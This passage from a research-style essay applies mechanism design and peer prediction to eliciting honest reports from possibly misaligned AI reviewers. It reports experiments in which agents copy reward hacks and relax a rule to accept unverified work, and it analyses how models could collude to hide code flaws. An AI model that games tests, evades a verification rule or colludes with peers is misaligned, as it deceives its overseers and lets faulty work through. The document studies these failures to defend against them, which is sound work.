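Payments also help when agents have private information. Hitoshi Matsushima's *Bayesian monotonicity with side payments* (1993) showed that a designer who can use payments doesn't need Bayesian monotonicity. The remaining obstacle is *consistent deception*, in which false reports reproduce the statistical pattern of honest ones. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) builds on the same idea and allows agents to randomise which evidence they show.

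In the example of the two models that may be misaligned, each model is aligned with probability 0.5 and believes with probability 0.9 that its peer is the same type. Suppose aligned models claim to be misaligned and misaligned models claim to be aligned. An aligned model then expects its peer to report "misaligned" with probability 0.9, as an honest misaligned model would. Scores based on the reports therefore can't distinguish this swap from honesty, and the developer trusts the misaligned models instead of the aligned ones.

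When the prior favors one type over the other, a bet can separate honest models from models that both report the opposite of their true type. Suppose both models are aligned with probability 0.55, both are misaligned with probability 0.35, and exactly one is aligned with probability 0.10. If both report honestly, a misaligned model expects its peer to report "misaligned" with probability 7/8. If both report the opposite type, an aligned model expects that same report with probability 11/12. Consider a bet that wins 1 point if the peer reports "misaligned" and loses 9 points otherwise. Its expected value is −1/4 for the honest misaligned model and +1/6 for the aligned model that is lying.

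Abreu and Matsushima (1992) found that small fines can replace an integer game. *Honesty and Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions with Asymmetric Information* (Matsushima, 2021) uses a version of their method. Each agent simultaneously submits a reference report, which the designer must have some reason to trust, and, say, a hundred further copies. The designer picks one copy number at random and acts on that copy from every agent. If lying in every copy could gain an agent at most 3 points, lying in a single copy gains it at most 0.03. The designer then checks the copies in order, fines the first agent to depart from its own reference report 0.1 points, and adds a tiny fine for each departure.

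In the first copy, an agent whose colleague lies can avoid the fine by telling the truth. If the colleague tells the truth, honesty is already a best choice because the rule is incentive compatible, and the tiny charge breaks any tie in favor of honesty. So neither agent lies in the first copy. Once both know this, the same argument applies to the second copy, and so on to the hundredth. The fines stay small, but the agents need a hundred steps of reasoning about each other's reasoning.

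Serrano and Vohra instead relax the goal to *virtual implementation*, in which the designer accepts a rule that differs from the wanted rule f with arbitrarily small probability. An objection can then concern an incentive-compatible rule other than f, which makes objections much easier to find. Their theorem covers two agents, and they give a simple sufficient condition called *type diversity*, which requires an agent's types to have different preferences over the available outcomes. Almost all settings with three or more outcomes satisfy it.

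In the basic code review, both types get 1 from approving, so they fail the condition if approvals are the only outcomes. But the designer could add a ticket that pays 1 point if the code turns out to be sound, which is worth 2/3 to an H reviewer and nothing to an L reviewer. The designer could then, with a small probability, hand out tickets instead of acting on the reports. Checking the code helps here too, though the theorem covers only agents that don't randomise.

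### Using a fact that everybody knows

Since 2017, Ollár and Penta have studied full implementation for designers who know only a few facts about agents' beliefs, such as what everyone expects the average type to be. They start from payments that make honesty an equilibrium, then add a term that leaves honesty optimal but changes how agents respond to one another's lies.

Suppose each agent reports how many hours it would need for a task. True values lie between 5 and 15, reports can range from 0 to 20, and everyone expects the others' true values to average 10. The existing payments lead each agent to exaggerate by 1.5 hours for every hour it expects the others to exaggerate on average. If nobody exaggerates, honesty is best. But if everyone else reports 20, an agent expects an average exaggeration of 10 hours and wants to add 15 to its own true value, so it reports 20 as well.

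The designer can subtract m(x − 10) from each agent's payment, where m is the agent's own report and x is the average of the others' reports. If the others are honest, x − 10 is zero on average, so the term gives the agent no reason to change its report. If the others exaggerate, the term reduces the agent's payment more the higher its report. Suppose payments are scaled so that each hour of exaggeration an agent expects from the others leads it to exaggerate by 0.5 hours instead of 1.5. Then an agent that expects the others to exaggerate by at most 10 hours will exaggerate by at most 5. Knowing that, the others will exaggerate by at most 2.5, and so on until only honest reports remain.

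An agent's own interest in the outcome can similarly keep it close to the truth. In the coupled rewards of Bergemann and colleagues, two agents know the right action θ but have opposite biases. Suppose one wants θ + 1 and the other θ − 1, and each loses the square of its distance from what it wants. If the designer also penalizes each agent by 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions, the only equilibrium is for them to choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1. The penalty alone would let the agents settle on any common action, but each agent's private goal keeps it near θ, and the biases cancel. However, the designer has to know how the two biases are related, and the general construction assumes that one falls as the other rises.

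### A slight chance that somebody is honest

The anchor can also be an agent that prefers to tell the truth, and this agent doesn't have to exist. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, study agents who all know the true state and each report a probability distribution over the possible states. Each agent pays the squared distance between its report and the others' reports. A selfish agent cares only about this payment. An honest agent also has a preference, which can be arbitrarily weak, for putting more weight on the true state.

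The agents' selfishness is *common knowledge* if they are all selfish, all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. *Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* (Matsushima, 2022) points out that any shared lie is then an equilibrium. Matsushima and Noda prove that truth is the only equilibrium if and only if the agents' selfishness is never common knowledge. Truth can therefore be the only equilibrium even when all the agents are selfish and all of them know it.

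For example, suppose there are two agents, the code is faulty, and everyone starts by giving "faulty" a probability of zero. An honest agent whose penalty for lying is 0.1 times the probability it puts on the false answer does best to report 0.05 more than it expects from its colleague. A selfish agent that thinks its colleague has a 20% chance of being honest therefore expects a report of 0.01 on average, and matches it. A selfish agent that is sure its colleague is selfish, but thinks the colleague may suspect it of being honest, also raises its report a little. The honest agent now expects a higher report from its colleague, so it raises its own, and the others follow until all of them report the truth.

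The proof starts with the agent that puts the least weight on the truth in equilibrium. Suppose this weight is below 1. The agent can't be honest, because an honest agent puts more weight on the truth than the average it expects. So it is selfish and matches that average exactly. Since no agent puts less weight on the truth, it must be certain that all the others put the same minimum weight on it, and therefore that they are selfish too. They must also be certain that the others are selfish, and so on. Their selfishness is then common knowledge, which contradicts the assumption.

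Reviewers don't all see the same thing, so a mechanism can't rely on their reports matching. Matsushima and Noda extend their result to private information, but only where each agent has two possible signals and expects the other to have seen the same one. The code review doesn't meet this condition, because an L reviewer knows that its colleague is H. Matsushima's 2021 paper requires only *information diversity*, under which no two of an agent's signals shift its belief about another agent in the same direction. The code review meets this requirement. Before reading the file, a reviewer believes there is a 3/4 chance that its colleague is H, and finding nothing lowers this to 2/3, while finding the flaw raises it to 1. If information diversity holds and selfishness is not common knowledge, every incentive-compatible rule can be carried out by a mechanism with a unique equilibrium.

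The mechanism asks each agent for a series of messages at once. The payment for the first message leads a selfish agent to state the prior, which reveals nothing, while an honest agent reveals its type. Each later message is scored as a forecast of the colleague's previous one. For example, a selfish L reviewer that gives its colleague a 1% chance of being honest expects the colleague's first message to put an average weight of 0.7525 on H, compared with 0.75 under the prior. Its best second message therefore leans slightly toward L. The designer treats that lean as a full report of L when scoring the next message, so the incentive grows for agents further along the chain. By the last of these messages, every agent has revealed its type, and the designer can use the revealed types as the reference for Abreu and Matsushima's fines.

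The first link in this chain is weak. By ignoring the 1% chance, the L reviewer would lose only 2 × 0.0025² points, or about 1/80,000 of a point at a score scale of 1. Agents also have to follow the chain through several levels of belief, and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) suggests that language models may do this badly. In its auction experiments, prompting models to consider what other bidders thought they would do moved the average bid from 2.67 below the best bid to 3.47 below. This evidence is indirect, because an agent in those auctions should ignore the other bidders altogether.

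A more basic difficulty is that the argument needs the possible exception to be honest. If agents could imagine only an exception who slightly preferred lying, the same steps would lead every selfish agent to lie. Matsushima accepts that the result could fail if agents expect others to be adversarial. Matsushima and Noda think reports would still end up near the truth if such motives were weaker than honesty, and they cite a review of 90 studies in which people gave up much of what they could have gained by lying. A developer worried about misaligned models can't assume that the models would do the same. Matsushima and Noda also warn that selfish agents who think they are all alike may well have common knowledge of their selfishness. They recommend recruiting participants from diverse backgrounds, and using two copies of one model is nearly the opposite of that.

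### Which equilibrium the agents will reach

A designer who can't remove the bad equilibria can try to make them less rewarding. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed in 2019 to reward agents according to the mutual information between their reports. An agent can't increase this by garbling what it saw, so no other equilibrium is rewarded more than honesty. In the code review, the mutual information is about 0.085 nats for honest reports, about 0.0003 for the hidden flaws, and zero for the fixed script and random reports. Swapping the labels still earns the same reward as honesty. The designer also needs many similar tasks to estimate mutual information, and the agents still have to reach the highest-reward equilibrium without a binding agreement.

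Some economists discard equilibria that look implausible. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) keeps only those that are limits of behaviour in which agents send messages with higher payoffs more often. Trained models plausibly behave this way, but all three bad equilibria in the code review pass the test. Near the random-report equilibrium, for example, both reviewers could report L slightly more than 1/6 of the time. Reporting H would then have a slightly higher payoff, and they would be reporting H more often than L.

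Training gives a more direct way to think about selection, since it adjusts a model step by step toward whatever has earned more reward. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies agents that learn this way. It shows that agents don't necessarily converge to honesty just because they have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. But they do converge to honesty under a mechanism called correlated agreement if their updates depend only on their accumulated rewards. This mechanism rewards matching answers on the same task and penalises matches across different tasks.

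The quadratic peer score has no such guarantee, and where the reviewers end up depends on where they start. Suppose two identical reviewers learn in small steps, raising the odds of whichever report scores better. If they begin by choosing reports with a coin toss, they become honest. If they begin by reporting H 95% of the time whatever they find, they end up with reports that do not reveal the flaws. At first both learn to report L more often, because it is rare and scores well. But they find nothing three times as often as they find the flaw, so they learn to invent flaws faster than they learn to report real ones. Once invented flaws are common enough, a reviewer that found the flaw scores better by reporting that it found nothing. Any small difference between the two reviewers then grows, until one always reports H and the other always reports L.

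A model is more likely to start with a habit of approving code, so the developer shouldn't rely on chance to reach the honest equilibrium. If a reviewer's colleague never invents flaws, the reviewer scores higher by being honest as long as the colleague reports more than half of the flaws it finds. The developer could first train both reviewers on code with known flaws until each reports more than half of the flaws it finds, and only then switch to peer scores.

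## Keeping agents from agreeing on false reports

Even if training brings both reviewers to the honest equilibrium, they could still earn more by lying together. *Collusion* means agents coordinate their reports to raise their joint reward. The bad equilibria described so far require no agreement, because each agent does what is best for itself given what it expects of the other. If one agent could do better by breaking a collusive plan, the plan holds only if something enforces it or the agents care about each other's rewards.

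Removing bad equilibria doesn't rule out collusion. Research on robust implementation looks for mechanisms that work whatever agents believe about one another. Guo and Yannelis (2021) point out that this research had assumed agents act separately.

### What two reviewers gain by lying together

In the two-agent example, the combined score of the two reviewers depends only on what they report. At a score scale of 1, the totals are:

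| Reports | Combined score |
| --- | --- |
| Both report H (found nothing) | 14/9 |
| One reports H, the other L (found the flaw) | 10/9 |
| Both report L | −2 |

Honest reviewers both report H on the sound half of the changes, and one reports L on the faulty half. Their combined score averages 4/3. If they both always report H, their combined score is 14/9 every time, a gain of 2/9. The designer then approves everything and is right half the time. A larger score scale Λ makes the problem worse because it multiplies the joint gain.

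Reviewers that meet only once and care only about their own scores will not keep the bargain. Whatever it found, a reviewer that expects its colleague to report H earns 7/9 by keeping the bargain and 1 by reporting L.

Working together repeatedly can give the reviewers a reason to keep the bargain. Suppose they share a series of changes, and a single breach makes both of them honest from then on. A reviewer that breaks the bargain gains 2/9 once but gives up 7/9 − 2/3 = 1/9 on each later change, so the bargain is worth keeping if the reviewers expect to share at least two more. They would also detect a breach, because a reviewer that reports H and is then told to withhold approval can infer that its colleague reported L.

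A shared objective can lead agents to make false reports even without repeated interaction. A reviewer that hides a flaw loses 2/9 of a point, but its colleague gains 2/3, because the colleague's report of H now scores 7/9 instead of 1/9. A reviewer therefore benefits from hiding the flaw if it values its colleague's points at more than a third of its own. Copies of one model might behave this way if their training rewarded the team's total. Raising Λ wouldn't help, since it multiplies the reviewer's loss and the colleague's gain by the same factor.

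In fact, no reward based on reports alone can give such a pair a positive reason to be honest. Honest reviewers submit two H reports on sound code, and one H and one L on faulty code. If one of these combinations pays the pair more, the pair will submit it every time. If both pay the same, the pair has no reason to lie, but no reason to tell the truth either. (This assumes that the reviewers don't themselves care whether the code is sound.)

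### Two theories of what collusion costs

In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) show how collusion limits schemes that exploit correlated information. In their model, two people each place a high or low value on a public good, and their values are positively correlated. A planner decides how much of the good to provide and how much to tax each person. If the two people act separately, side bets like Crémer and McLean's let the planner provide the ideal amount and leave neither person with any surplus, however weak the correlation.

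Laffont and Martimort then add an outsider who organises the pair without knowing their values. To maximise the pair's combined payoff, the outsider offers a side contract that specifies what each person reports and any payments between them. Laffont and Martimort assume that the outsider can enforce this contract, as a stand-in for repeated dealings, and that both people have already joined the planner's scheme.

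When the correlation is weak, the planner's side bets have to be very large. The planner imposes a heavy tax if both people claim a high value and pays a large reward if both claim a low one. Two people with high values would escape the tax by having one of them claim a low value. If only one has a high value, both would claim low values to collect the reward. To prevent this collusion, the planner has to shrink the bets, which leaves people with high values some surplus. To limit that surplus, the planner provides less than the ideal amount of the good whenever someone claims a low value.

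Collusion causes the planner no extra loss when the values are independent. When they are almost perfectly correlated, the planner can again get close to the ideal by providing nothing if the two reports differ. This breaks up the coalition, and it rarely wastes anything because the two values rarely differ.

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, are more optimistic. In their opening example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a standard auction, the cheaper supplier wins and receives the other's bid, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers collude, the loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1. In Che and Kim's scheme, the buyer instead pays a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the lower bidder its bid to do the job. The cheaper supplier still does the work, and because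 the buyer's price is fixed, the suppliers can't raise it by colluding.

Che and Kim call this "selling the firm" to the agents. In the general version, the designer's net payoff is the same for every combination of reports. For each report it could make, each type of agent expects the same payment as under the original scheme, so honesty remains an equilibrium. If types are independent, payments with both properties exist whatever the coalition is trying to achieve.

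If types are correlated, the number of agents matters. With two agents and two types each, the designer has 8 payments to choose and 12 equations to satisfy, so there is generally no solution. Adding a third agent with three types gives 36 payments and 29 equations, and a solution almost always exists. The two papers reach different conclusions because Laffont and Martimort's model has only two agents.

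Che and Kim's result can fail if only two of three agents collude, and Che and Kim leave open what preventing this would cost when types are correlated. They also assume that agents don't mind risk and don't collude over whether to take part. In the procurement example, the suppliers could agree to refuse the contract whenever their costs were above 2/3.

Neither result applies directly to the code review. Laffont and Martimort assume positive correlation, but a reviewer that finds the flaw becomes certain that its colleague found nothing, so the reviewers' types are negatively correlated. Che and Kim's guarantee covers the designer's payoff after payments. If agents bring about a worse decision for the designer, the designer makes up the loss by paying them less. A developer can't make up for merging faulty code by giving the reviewers less training reward, and couldn't work out how much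 to take away without knowing that the code was faulty.

### Changing who pays and who is matched

A designer can fix the total of all the scores so that the agents can't raise it even if they all collude. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum has this property when its two parts have equal weight. With two reviewers, giving each one its own score minus its colleague's fixes the total at zero, but honesty is then no longer an equilibrium. An H reviewer with an honest colleague would expect −8/27 from reporting H and 16/27 from reporting L.

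No other way of moving points between the two reviewers does better. Let the first reviewer receive a if both report H, b if only the second reports L, c if only the first reports L, and d if both report L. The second reviewer loses whatever the first receives. For an L reviewer to be honest in either position, we need c ≥ a and a ≥ b. For an H reviewer to be honest in either position, we need

2a + b ≥ 2c + d and 2b + d ≥ 2a + c.

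Adding these two inequalities gives b ≥ c, so a, b and c must all be equal. The same two inequalities then imply that d equals them too. The payment is therefore the same whatever the reviewers report, so neither reviewer earns more by being honest.

Adding a third agent solves this problem. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget in an early version of peer prediction by charging each payment to someone other than the agent whose report is being predicted. In the code review, a third agent could pay whatever the two reviewers earn. Its own reports don't affect the charge, so the charge gives it no reason to lie.

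The three agents then can't raise their total score by colluding, but the two reviewers can still take an extra 2/9 of a point from the third agent by always reporting H. If all three collude, their scores cancel out, so even a small private interest in getting code approved could lead them to lie, and scaling up the scores wouldn't prevent this.

Drawing each reviewer's partner at random from a large pool keeps small groups from gaining by conspiring. Suppose two reviewers from the pool read each change without knowing who the other is, and some of the pool form a ring that always reports H. A member that hides a flaw loses 2/9 of a point and raises its partner's score by 2/3 of a point, which helps the ring only if the partner is also a member. Members therefore gain on average only if more than a third of their partners belong to the ring. In a pool of 100, the ring would need at least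 35 members.

This works only if the reviewers can't recognise each other. Otherwise, members of a ring could wait until they were paired together to hide flaws from outsiders. The pool also has to be diverse, because a hundred copies of one model could amount to a single ring. Experiments on language models, such as those in Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), can test how well peer scores work when half or more of the participants deceive.

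### Cheating that spreads without a bargain

Limiting communication makes it harder for agents to strike a bargain, but they can pick up bad behaviour just by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to work around the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

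In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Persuasion seemed to play no part, since in a separate experiment 53 of 84 agents cheated when the teammate also recommended the cheat in the team chat, and 54 of 84 cheated when the teammate made no recommendation.

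Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem every agent in the networks followed the rule.

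These agents weren't earning peer scores, so the experiments don't show how a peer-scored group would behave. They do suggest that a designer should be careful about publishing reports together with their scores. Simultaneous reporting stops agents from copying each other within a round, but they could still copy a false report that scored well in the previous round.

Cutting off all communication would also silence honest agents. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. Warnings worked much better if they came before the system had approved the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when the same cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

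Mixing model families might help, since the models in these experiments behaved very differently. When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a designer can't count on the same family always being more honest. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

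Mixing families can also weaken the correlation that the peer score relies on. Making up for this requires a larger Λ, which increases what the agents could gain by colluding.

### Checking the outcome or checking the evidence

Occasionally checking reports against the truth can remove the incentive for a joint lie. In the two-agent example, honest reviewers never both report H on faulty code, so the designer can fine them whenever a check shows that they did. The joint lie raises their combined score on a faulty change from 10/9 to 14/9. If the designer checks one change in a hundred at random, a combined fine of 45 points is enough to cancel this gain when the score scale Λ is 1, and the fine must grow in proportion to Λ. Honesty then gives the pair its highest total, so even reviewers with a shared objective would be honest. However, real reviewers will sometimes both miss a flaw, and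 this fine would punish them for an honest mistake.

Telling agents whether their verdicts were right can also teach them to stop checking. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two copies of a model work together for ten episodes. In each one, both copies solve a task, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. But the logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the only permitted verdict is to reject.

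The partner's work is correct about 87% of the time, and agents earn points when their verdicts match the facts, so an agent that follows the rule is repeatedly told that it was wrong. Before any special training, Qwen3.6-27B rejected the work at first, then wrote itself notes relaxing the rule and began to accept. Over ten episodes, both copies accepted without the log 65% of the time. Among the ten models in the original study, the rate on the same tasks ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Being good at the tasks did not prevent this, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and had a rate of 82%.

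Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but the agents don't have to arrange it. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent that accepts it without checking it earns 10p points on average, and one that rejects it without checking earns 10(1 − p). Whenever p is above 1/2, each agent does better on its own by accepting.

A penalty for accepting bad work can reverse this incentive, but it has to grow as agents become more reliable. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for a wrong acceptance must exceed (4p − 2)/(1 − p). This minimum is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 196 when p is 0.99.

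Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward based on the evidence behind each verdict. An agent with the full log gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log lost 1 point for accepting and got 0 for rejecting. Agents also earned a reward for solving their own tasks. In a comparison after four training updates, leaving out this task reward lowered task success from 86.7% to 80.8%. The full training took 192 interactions of six episodes each. The researchers then tested the model for ten episodes on ten task sequences it hadn't trained on.

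| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows cover only the version of the game in which the log can't get through. In another version, agents could send the whole log. The trained model accepted 92% of the time after receiving it, about as often as before training, so it hadn't simply learned to reject everything. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

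In the game, limiting communication had another drawback, because the message limit kept the evidence from reaching the reviewer. Shi and colleagues found that limiting agents' memory of earlier episodes reduced mutual approval, but Luo and colleagues object that agents need this memory for long tasks. Preventing the habit may also be easier than breaking it. Luo and colleagues cite research by Joshua Adrian Cahyono in which agents kept accepting unverified work after the incentive was gone and they had a new partner.

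The training relied on knowing which tasks the agents had solved correctly and on a program that checked whether the log had arrived. The same approach could work for a rule such as "approve only after the tests pass". Luo and colleagues say it doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess, and designers who turn to peer scores are often working with such rules.

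## Working with limited rewards and mistaken assumptions about beliefs

Two reviewers that never collude and care only about their scores can still report falsely if the designer is wrong about what they believe. The peer reward relies on a table of every type's beliefs and on a score that the designer can scale up without limit. In practice, the table will contain mistakes and rewards will be limited.

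### When the table of beliefs is wrong

In the table for the two-agent example, a type H reviewer, which found nothing, gives its colleague a 2/3 chance of being H, based on the assumption that half of all changes are sound. Suppose the reviewer instead believes that about 82% are sound, perhaps because it has seen more recent code than the designer. After finding nothing, it should give its colleague a 0.9 chance of being H. If the colleague is honest, the reviewer expects 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 1/9 = 0.71 from reporting H and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 from claiming to have found a flaw. So it always claims to have found one, and the designer rejects every sound change.

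The reviewer switches from honesty to lying when its belief passes 5/6, the midpoint between the two listed beliefs, 2/3 and 1. It reaches that point if it thinks more than 5/7 of changes are sound. Even a smaller mistake makes honesty more expensive to maintain:

| Chance an H reviewer gives its colleague of being H | Average score for reporting H | Average score for reporting L | Smallest Λ if lying could gain it 1 point |
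| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 (as listed) | 0.56 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 22.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 | None is enough |

At 0.90, raising the score scale Λ only strengthens the reason to lie.

This follows from the quadratic rule, under which an agent scores best by naming the type whose listed belief is nearest its own. Suppose two types' listed beliefs are a distance d apart, and the designer has misjudged an agent's belief by a distance e. Lying lowers the agent's expected score by at least d² − 2de, instead of d². The designer therefore needs Λ ≥ M/(d² − 2de) to outweigh a private gain of up to M. Once e reaches d/2, there may be no Λ that works.

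This could matter a lot for the two models that may be misaligned. In the table for that example, an aligned model gives its peer a 0.9 chance of being aligned, and a misaligned model gives it a 0.1 chance. An unusually suspicious aligned model that puts the chance at 0.4 is closer to the misaligned model's 0.1, so it would score better by claiming to be misaligned. Likewise, a misaligned model that trusts its peer would score better by claiming to be aligned.

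### Relying less on what agents believe

Economists have recognised this weakness since at least 1987, when Robert Wilson called for a "repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions" in game theory, a line that Ollár and Penta quote. Bergemann and Morris responded in their 2005 paper *Robust Mechanism Design* with a *belief-free* approach, in which mechanisms must work whatever agents believe about one another. Bergemann and Morris also co-wrote the paper that proposes the peer reward, and they still want mechanisms to rely less on beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues also want mechanisms that don't demand too much strategic reasoning from agents.

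A belief-free mechanism can't use peer scores, because payments based on beliefs don't help when every type might hold the same belief. The designer has to rely instead on differences in what agents want.

These differences may be in the wrong direction. Take the harder version of the code review, in which an H reviewer values approving at 1 and an L reviewer, which found the flaw, values it at 2. Suppose the colleague has reported H, so that reporting H leads to approval and reporting L doesn't. The designer can offer a bonus for reporting L, but an H reviewer will invent a flaw if the bonus is more than 1, and an L reviewer will hide a real one if it is less than 2, so no bonus keeps both honest. If the values were the other way round, a bonus of 1.5 would work whatever the reviewers believed. Roughly, for honesty not to depend on beliefs, the rule must give approval to the types that value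 it more, and a developer worried about misalignment often wants to do the opposite.

In Ollár and Penta's framework, the designer lists a set of possible beliefs for each type of agent, and requires honesty to be best for every belief in the set. They point out that the standard model, where each set contains one belief, and the belief-free model, where each set contains all beliefs, are the two extreme cases of this framework. The agents don't need to know the sets.

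Suppose the designer knows only that an H reviewer's belief is between 0.6 and 0.75 and an L reviewer's is between 0.95 and 1. With the original score table, an H reviewer loses at least 1/9 of a point by lying, and an L reviewer loses at least 0.156. If lying could gain either of them 1 point, a score scale of 9 would keep both honest across the whole range. That is twice the scale of 4.5 needed when the designer knows the exact beliefs.

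The designer may need only one fact about beliefs. In one of Ollár and Penta's examples, a government decides how much to spend on reducing pollution. It wants to spend K times the sum of two people's productivities, each between 0 and 1, but the more productive the second person is, the more they dislike the spending. The government knows only that a person with productivity θ expects the other's productivity to average γθ/2 + (1 − γ)/2, where γ measures how strongly that expectation depends on θ.

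The government can add a payment that changes with the second person's report m at the rate

A × [the other's report − (γm/2 + (1 − γ)/2)].

If both people are honest, this rate is zero on average, so a slight lie gains nothing. Exaggerating further makes the rate negative, which discourages larger lies. The payment overcomes the person's interest in lying if A is greater than 2K/γ. With K = 1, A must exceed 2 when γ is 1, and 200 when γ is 0.01. The government doesn't need to know the full distribution of anyone's beliefs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove a theorem that allows priors to differ when the pool of agents is large.

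### Learning the beliefs over time

A designer who starts with no table can try to build one from the agents' reports. But a reward based on a bad table encourages lies, and the designer would then learn from those lies. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, solve this in two stages. First, the designer gets the true answers to some tasks from an outside expert and rewards agents for matching them. This keeps agents honest if they are sufficiently more likely to see the right answer than any wrong one. The designer uses their reports to estimate how well each agent's observation predicts another's.

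In the second stage, the designer stops checking the answers and rewards agents by comparing their reports. It adds a safety margin to the rewards, so that agents still do better by being honest if the estimates are slightly off. As more reports come in, it updates the estimates and shrinks the margin. Each round of rewards lasts twice as long as the one before.

Adding a margin to the rewards helps protect against a mistaken table. Suppose two agents label pictures as cats or tigers, each with 90% accuracy, and looking at a picture takes effort worth 0.1 points. The smallest suitable reward for agreeing is 5/32 of a point, with an equal penalty for disagreeing. An honest agent then earns 0.1 points on average, exactly enough to cover the effort. But if the agents are only 80% accurate, they earn 0.056 points and stop looking. Raising the reward and penalty to a whole point keeps them honest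 at any shared accuracy from about 66% to 100%.

Han and colleagues prove that their rewards still work if each estimated probability is off by no more than the safety margin divided by twice the largest payment. They also simulated a million tasks with three agents that were 68%, 70% and 72% accurate. In 1,000 runs, lying would never have earned an agent more than telling the truth. The simulated agents were always truthful, and the researchers calculated what lying would have earned, so the simulation tested the rewards and not how agents respond to them.

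The first stage took about 100,000 tasks with known answers, which is a lot for a designer who is using peer scores because answers are hard to check. The method also assumes that agents care only about the current reward and have no private stake in the outcome. An agent that looked further ahead might lie now to get an easier reward schedule later.

### What a limit on rewards does

A cap on rewards limits which lies a designer can deter, and the limit is tightest when beliefs are close together. When one type of agent gave its peer a 0.66 chance of being aligned and another gave 0.67, deterring a lie that gained the agent 1 point required multiplying the scores by 5,000. Individual rewards would then reach about 3,900 points.

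Most of that payment depends only on the peer's report, which the agent can't change, so the designer can remove that part without affecting the agent's incentives. For each report the peer might make, the designer subtracts the average of the agent's two possible scores from both. The largest payment then falls to about 67 points. Under a cap of 10, the designer can now deter lies that would gain the agent up to about 0.15 of a point, compared with 0.003 before. Halving the difference between two beliefs now doubles the largest payment instead of quadrupling it. But the scores are no easier to learn from, because the difference between an agent's two possible scores varies as much as before.

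Limited rewards cause a different problem if agents can report any probability. Suppose an agent believes an event has probability p, reports r, and loses Λ(r − p)² on average. It also gains cr, because a higher forecast raises the chance of a decision it likes. It does best to report p + c/(2Λ). A larger Λ shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because the squared penalty for a small lie is almost zero. The peer reward avoids this by making agents choose from a finite list of types, so that even the smallest lie carries a penalty of Λδ, where δ is the belief gap.

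*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves a general version of this result for forecasters who have an outside interest in the decision their forecasts inform. An example is a climate scientist who advises a city on flood barriers and has ties to a construction company. If the decision depends on the forecasts at all, no finite budget can guarantee that it is free of manipulation. The worst-case error in the decision is at least the forecasters' total outside interest divided by the budget, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the decision is to the forecasts.

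If the city spends in proportion to the average forecast, it can halve this minimum error by doubling either its budget or the number of forecasters. Wüthrich and colleagues also design payments that come close to the minimum by concentrating the incentives where the decision responds most to the forecasts. If the outside interest instead comes from someone paying bribes, a finite budget can make bribery unprofitable, so the forecasters tell the truth. All these results assume that the designer eventually sees whether the event happened.

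### Why a training reward has no fixed size

The formula for Λ compares the score with the agent's private payoff, so both must be in the same unit. A common way of training language models removes that unit. The developer samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the results by their standard deviation. Han and colleagues note that multiplying an agent's whole reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change how a risk-neutral agent behaves. With this normalisation, those changes don't alter the training updates either.

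Suppose a developer samples four reports from an L reviewer whose colleague has reported H. Two are honest and score 1, and two are false and score 7/9. After normalising, the honest reports get +1 and the false ones get −1. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 before normalising gives the same result. Λ matters only if the reward also includes something else, such as points for pleasing a user, in which case raising Λ makes the peer score a larger share of the total. But if the reviewer's preference for approving comes from earlier training, raising Λ does not help outweigh it.

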